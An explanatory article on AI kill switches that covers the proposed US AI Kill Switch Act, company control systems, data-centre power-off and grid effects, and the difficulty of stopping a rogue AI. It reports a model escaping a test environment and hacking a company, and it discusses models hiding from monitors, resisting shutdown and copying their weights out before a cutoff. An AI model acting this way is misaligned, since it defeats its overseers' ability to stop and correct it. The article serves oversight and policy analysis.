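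Lawmakers want to require some AI companies to be able to stop a model. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that run an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

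The computing test can be turned into operations with the figures for DeepSeek-V3. At $2 per GPU hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, against the 2.788 million that V3 took. The threshold is therefore about

$$\frac{50}{2.788}\times3.3\times10^{24}\approx6\times10^{25}$$

operations, if other companies trained as DeepSeek did. V3 itself, at about $5.6 million, would be far below it. So might some leading models, given that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The outcome would depend partly on whether "developed" includes experiments and failed runs, which DeepSeek's figure leaves out. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $17 million next year. The bill allows for this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year.

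The revenue test leaves out a company that has trained a powerful model but not yet sold access to it. It also leaves out a new company in its first year of large sales, because only the previous year counts.

A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from generating output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
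- shut the system down.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the abilities the bill requires. In the bill text that the office published, the Secretary only has to consider requiring it. The Secretary must also consider requiring a way to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would help a hospital that depended on the model. The bill doesn't require anything in hardware. A system like Control Room could meet much of the requirement if it were extended to a company's public products.

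### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
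- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only deaths and damage are defined by numbers. These measure harm that has already happened, whereas a converter's overcurrent trip acts on a current that would cause harm if it continued. The other three kinds allow an earlier order, but somebody has to interpret what the system was doing. A loss-of-control scenario includes a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Investigators could establish either from computer records, but a concealed intention would be much harder to prove.

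The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, but it might also exclude the incident that Lieu's office gives as a reason for the bill, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the model got out. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The bill would be clearer if it excluded only events that stay inside the test environment.

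Companies would do most of the detection themselves and would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If a company took all 15 days, the attack would probably have ended long before the government learned of it. The federal order is therefore better suited to a company that refuses to stop a persistently dangerous system than to an agent in the middle of a break-in.

### Orders, records and fines

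A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", tell users as far as it could and confirm that it had acted. The government would then check by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

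A halt order under the bill would act like a latch in a converter, with no expiry date and no test for restarting. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so the order would stop the system without destroying it. The company would also have to preserve the model's telemetry, which would help people find the cause, as the fault log on an imperix controller does. Preserving these records is easier after a software halt than after a power cut, which erases whatever exists only in the chips' memory.

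A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for breaking the part that covers emergency orders. If its revenue from a model were higher than that, it would take in more by ignoring an emergency order than it paid in fines, although revenue isn't profit and the government could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill is more lenient about switches that don't work. A technical defect isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose that a defect disables the switch once a year and the repair takes all 30 days. The switch is then unavailable for

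$$\frac{30}{365}\approx8\%$$

of the time, which is within the band for SIL 1, the lowest grade for a safety function. The real figure would be worse, because the 30 days begin only when someone finds the defect. The bill sets no interval for testing the switch, and its standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. Adding a regular test to the Secretary's rules would probably do more for reliability than raising the fines.

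The U.S. Congress record shows that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In early September it was with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Goryachev.

### California, the Senate and the European Union

Feldgoise and colleagues list several related measures. Representative Kean has introduced another kill switch bill in the House, and S. 5417 is a Senate proposal. In mid-November they still described these bills as proposals. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch, with recommendations due on 16 November. The order didn't need a vote of the legislature, but it only starts work on a switch.

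The European Union already has a legal power of this sort. According to Goryachev, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the European Commission's AI Office request measures from providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market. Withdrawal is slower and broader than stopping a computing job, and it leaves copies outside the EU running.

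The company systems and the American bill divide the work of a protection circuit as follows.

| | Detector | Decision | Actuator | Fixed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Learned monitors and staff | A monitor or a person | The inference engine refuses requests | None |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell | A supervisor that reads outgoing requests | Written permissions | The supervisor blocks the request | None |
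| NVIDIA's Sentry | A gateway and memory inspection, partly learned | Written rules, AI classifiers or an outside system | The BlueField-4 blocks the agent's traffic | Silicon enforces rules that software sets |
| H.R. 9917 | Company reports and government investigation | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company's own systems | None required |

### One switch or several

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches. They sort interventions into levels, from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which a model acts. At each level, an intervention can be narrow or broad. A network operator, for example, can block one address or cut the connections between many.

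If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the company that runs it can block the criminal's account or address without interrupting anyone else's service. But an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may be running on several companies' machines, so stopping it could take a combination of broad measures and a lot of coordination.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act put more weight on having one stop that is certain to work. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says advanced models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch". Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down.

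There is a good engineering argument for a single stop. Choosing the least disruptive intervention requires a diagnosis, which takes time. OpenAI's 30-minute window is for verifying an alert on computers the company controls. Finding an agent on someone else's network could take much longer. A single stop is also easier to test. With ten different switches, engineers have to test all ten, and the one needed in an emergency may be one that nobody has used for a year.

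Factory machines combine the two approaches, with both interlocks and an emergency stop. An AI company could do the same, suspending an account when it understands the problem and halting every copy of the model when it doesn't. A company that runs models on its own computers should build the broad stop first, because the narrow ones are safe to rely on only with a backup.

The argument for a single switch fails once a model has left those computers, because Control Room can't refuse a request that never reaches it. It also fails for a model whose weights are public, since the developer has no control over copies that others have downloaded. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary must consider how a company releases its weights, but no order to the developer could stop those copies.

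### Who may order a stop

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal website Lawfare, argues that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order for large American companies and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill is vaguer about what the order shuts off and when it is justified. An order has to be "proportionate" to the incident, and one official would decide both whether an incident had occurred and what response was proportionate.

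Without such a law, officials use whatever powers they have. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. A dedicated kill switch law would add a defined trigger and a right of appeal.

A mistaken order could do serious harm if a hospital or a power company depends on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but doesn't repeat this requirement among the conditions for an emergency order. A converter's designer calculates in advance what happens to the load when the supply trips. An AI company could similarly find out which customers can't tolerate a stop and rehearse moving them to a backup.

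The person with legal authority to order a halt may also have no means of carrying it out. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a switch, and point out that this need not be the model's developer or owner. OpenAI controls the permission system in its research clusters, but a rented server belongs to someone else. If the developer's software no longer responds, the server's owner may be the only one who can still disconnect the machine.

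## Cutting the power to a data centre

Disconnecting a machine needs no new chip and no help from its software. Many data centres already have a button that cuts the power to a whole room in case of fire.

### The emergency power-off button

An emergency power-off (EPO) button cuts power to the computers in a room, or in one zone of it. According to EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*, the button is meant to let firefighters cut the power to an electrical fire so that they can put it out safely. The button also stops the room's air conditioning. It operates a relay or similar device, which opens a circuit breaker that may be in another room.

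The button that cuts power to a data centre may work through a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when it receives a voltage. If the wire to the coil breaks, pressing the button leaves the computers running, so the button isn't fail-safe in the way that safe torque off is. A coil that opened the breaker when it lost voltage would be fail-safe, but any loose connection in its circuit would shut down the computers.

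Not every American data centre needs such a button, because the requirement comes from Article 645, an optional article of the National Electrical Code, which is a set of model wiring rules. A designer who follows it gets more freedom in running cables under a raised floor but must provide a way to disconnect the power. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* points out that rooms wired to the code's general rules need no button. Since 2011, sites that must run continuously, for reasons such as public safety or business continuity, have also been allowed to use an approved shutdown procedure instead, with qualified staff available around the clock. California is stricter, and *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations requires a means of disconnection for computer rooms, with controls at the main exits.

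Operators dislike emergency power off (EPO) buttons because most of the shutdowns they cause are accidental. EC&M cites industry studies in which EPO systems caused almost ten times as many disruptions by accident as through legitimate use. People have often mistaken the button for a door release, according to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*, which recommends a lift-up cover with an alarm.

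A cover on an emergency power-off (EPO) button won't stop someone who means to press it. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports that in April 2007 a disgruntled technician pressed the one at the data centre that controls California's electricity grid. This happened late on a Sunday, and officials said that during business hours the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States.

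### Why opening the utility feed isn't enough

Backup power is designed to keep a data centre's computers running when the grid connection is cut. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches them to batteries at once. A data-centre source quoted in The Register's *BA IT systems failure* (2017) said the batteries should last the minute or two that generators normally need to reach full power. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. EC&M's *Safe Installation of IT Equipment* (2025) similarly warns electricians that shutting off a room's main panel usually leaves equipment live.

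In most common setups, power from both the batteries and the generators flows through the UPS, so an effective cut has to be made between the UPS and the computers. The code's 2008 edition, which Solar365 reproduces, also requires the disconnect to separate the UPS battery from its load.

| Where someone opens the circuit | What happens to the computers |
|---|---|
| Utility feed | Batteries take over, then generators |
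| Utility feed, with the generators blocked | They run until the batteries are empty |
| Output of every central UPS | They stop at once, unless the racks have their own batteries |
| Inside each rack, after any batteries | They stop at once |
| Network links | They keep running but can't reach the outside |

The number of switches depends on whether the batteries are in central units or in the racks. *Incident Review*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, says that a central UPS unit typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts, while a rack unit supplies 3 to 4 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore have 20 to 50 central units or 25,000 to 33,000 rack units. A single button could open 50 breakers, but nobody could switch off 25,000 rack units by hand in an emergency. Sending each one a remote command would make the shutdown depend on software again.

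Texas has a law that some in the industry call the "Kill Switch Bill". Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6* explains that large sites connecting after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely in an emergency. Utility Dive adds that such sites must accept cuts when the operator has to shed load. The aim is to relieve the grid, not to stop the computers. A committee version of the bill, Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, lets the operator have large customers either run their backup generators or use less power, so a data centre with enough generators could comply without switching off any computers.

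### Six voltage dips in Virginia

An incident in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 showed that data centres' backup power protects their computers well but can disturb the grid. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to earth, failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers correctly disconnected the line.

Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so breakers often reconnect a line automatically to see whether the fault has gone. Here each end of the line tried three times. The two ends made their first attempts together and their later ones separately, so the line produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. NERC gives the times:

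| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | Original fault |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | First attempt, both ends |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | Second attempt, one end |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | Second attempt, other end |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | Third attempt, one end |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | Third attempt, other end |

During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40% of normal. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total, which batteries can easily bridge. But the controls at some data centres also counted the dips. Typically, if they detected three within a minute, they moved the whole site to backup power and, like a latch in a converter, kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand.

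At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. Some had rotary backup supplies, in which a flywheel provides power while a diesel engine starts, and these also usually need someone to switch them back to the grid.

The outcome depended heavily on the counter's threshold. With a threshold of four dips, the same sites would have left the grid about five seconds later. With five, they would have stayed connected, because no one-minute period contained more than four dips. NERC's review also recommends that grid companies allow for such losses when they set the timing of automatic reconnection.

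Only the lightning arrester malfunctioned. The line's protection cleared all six faults properly, and no utility equipment disconnected a data centre. Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the loss came from two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. For a single building, leaving the grid early is sensible, since switching to batteries costs almost nothing and losing a rack of computers costs a lot. But companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so thousands of devices reacted to the dips in the same way. A common-cause failure usually disables protections, but here the shared setting made them trip together.

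### What a mass shutdown would do to the grid

A grid's generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a lot of demand disappears, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In the 2024 event, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to lower it by switching off capacitor banks, which support the voltage. NERC considered neither level dangerous.

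Data centres in the same area dropped about 1,500 megawatts again in February 2025, and a loss in July 2026 was more than twice as large. On 22 July, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, a mechanical failure disabled another 230,000-volt line. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or 3.8%. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. The second wave is more worrying than the size of the loss, because it means that one group of protective disconnections can set off another.

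The computers inside generally keep working through such events, as Savalia explains, but the grid would react in much the same way if a kill switch had stopped them. A single 100-megawatt site is too small to matter. PJM, however, already serves about 10,000 megawatts of large data centres and similar loads. If they all stopped together, and the frequency rose in proportion to the 2024 event, the rise would be

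$$0.047\times\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}500}\approx0.31\text{ hertz}$$

This is only a rough guide, since generators respond more strongly to larger deviations. High voltage could be the greater problem in places like northern Virginia, where many data centres are close together. A software halt would disturb the grid less, because idle computers still draw some power.

Grid operators could cope much better with a staggered shutdown. Shutting down 10,000 megawatts of demand at 1,000 megawatts a minute would take ten minutes, which would give generators time to reduce their output. But a fast-spreading AI system might have to be stopped sooner, so anyone planning a mass shutdown should find out beforehand how much demand each grid can lose at once.

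### Rules that keep data centres connected

American reliability standards did not cover data centres when the 2026 event happened. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) had asked grid companies to take seven "essential actions", including collecting the settings of data centres' backup supplies, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. The companies had to report on their progress, but NERC couldn't penalise them for not taking the actions.

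On 16 July, six days before the larger Virginia event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, made the timetable binding. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by 31 December and a plan for the next phase by 1 March 2027. The first standards passed their final ballot in October, Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100,000 volts or more. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November, Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

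NERC's first phase leaves out ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance. PJM expects NERC's requirements on that in 2027, and in the meantime has proposed its own. If FERC approves them, they will take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites will have at least a year to comply. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, sets these minimum times:

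| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | It may disconnect |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Continuously |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site may draw less power during a dip, but must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The longest dip in 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, well within the quarter-second limit. The draft also bans disconnecting merely because a counter has reached its threshold. If a site's equipment needs a counter, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds, which is enough to cover the 2024 sequence.

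Texas moved sooner. Its grid operator, ERCOT, had ride-through requirements take effect on 1 August 2026, according to Savalia. ERCOT also requires detailed computer models to check that sites can meet them, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

Ride-through rules need not prevent an emergency stop, because they cover how a site responds to trouble on the grid. An owner can still switch off the computers. The communication links that NERC wants could carry a warning from the data centre to the grid operator. But PJM plans further rules on how quickly large sites may change their demand, and those should include an exception for emergencies.

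### The British Airways outage

Restoring the power can do more harm than cutting it. In May 2017, British Airways lost power at one of its two data centres at Heathrow. BusinessLIVE's *British Airways points to human error for May flight outage* (2017) quotes Willie Walsh, the head of the airline's parent company, as suggesting that an engineer had disconnected the supply and then reconnected it in "an uncontrolled and uncommanded fashion". The airline said that a surge when the power was reconnected had physically damaged its servers, and Walsh said the surge had also damaged distribution panels. The failure stranded 75,000 passengers, according to Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017).

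One Mile at a Time's *IAG CEO Denies That British Airways Had An “IT Failure”* reports Walsh as saying that the airline could have dealt with the loss of power alone "within a couple of hours". The data centre had a plan to restore power in stages, but staff apparently didn't follow it, according to The Conversation's *Only BA's computers crashed, not its aircraft*. Restoring power in stages helps because power supplies and cooling motors draw extra current as they start, and thousands starting together can overload the equipment that feeds them.

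This account comes mainly from the company. The Register found it odd that the surge had affected nobody else in the area, and nobody had yet explained why the second data centre also failed. Still, an AI data centre that shuts down in an emergency would also need a restart plan, and breakers that stay open until someone authorises the restart. Otherwise a well-meaning engineer could damage the servers and restart the dangerous system.

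An abrupt cut also erases any work that the computers haven't saved. For a training run, the loss may be small. If 2,048 GPUs save their progress every 30 minutes, a cut would waste 15 minutes of work on average, or 512 GPU hours. At the rental price that DeepSeek assumed, $2 per GPU hour, that is about $1,000, or $50,000 for 100,000 GPUs. An airline or a hospital could lose more, since a cut in the middle of an update may leave its records inconsistent.

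### Network first, then power

In a controlled (category 1) stop of a data centre, the backup batteries could serve as the timer. If staff blocked the generators and then disconnected the utility feed, the computers would have at least a minute or two to save their work. A program could make the batteries last longer by using less power, but it couldn't recharge them.

A dangerous model could use the same time to escape. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model takes

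$$\frac{140\times8}{10}=112\text{ seconds}$$

which is about as long as the batteries might last. Staff should therefore cut the network before anything else. In Hall's article on kill switches, Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, says that cutting either the servers' power or their network connection may be enough to stop a model.

If staff cut the network first, the computers can finish saving, and investigators can copy whatever is in memory before the power goes off. The weights on disk should survive with or without this step, which matters if the law requires the company to preserve them. Cutting the network still interrupts every customer on the site, and it works only if staff find every link, including those for remote maintenance.

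### Known sites and unknown copies

Vermeer describes a local cutoff as "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but a worldwide one as "almost impossible". Vermeer thinks local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but defenders have to know where the system is running.

Commercial models already run in several data centres at once, as Vox points out, so cutting the power at one leaves copies working in the others. A company that controls all the sites can shut them down one after another. An AI system that had copied itself to rented or stolen machines would be much harder to stop. Suppose that it was running at 100 sites and that each attempt to cut one off had a 99% chance of success. The chance of stopping every copy would be

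$$0.99^{100}\approx37\%$$

and a single surviving copy could make more. Even this calculation assumes that somebody has a complete list of the sites.

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to an AI system that has spread around the world and poses a catastrophic threat. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a huge area. The second is shutting down the global internet, and the third is sending specialised AI systems to track down the rogue one. The first two would disable hospitals, banks and power grids along with the target, and Hall describes the third as far more speculative than existing tools.

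Vermeer also doubts that companies would use even a simple local switch, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and sets them back against competitors. A power cut is especially damaging because it interrupts service to every customer on the site to stop one model. An owner who waited to be certain that a shutdown was needed might give the model enough time to copy itself to a site that nobody knew about.
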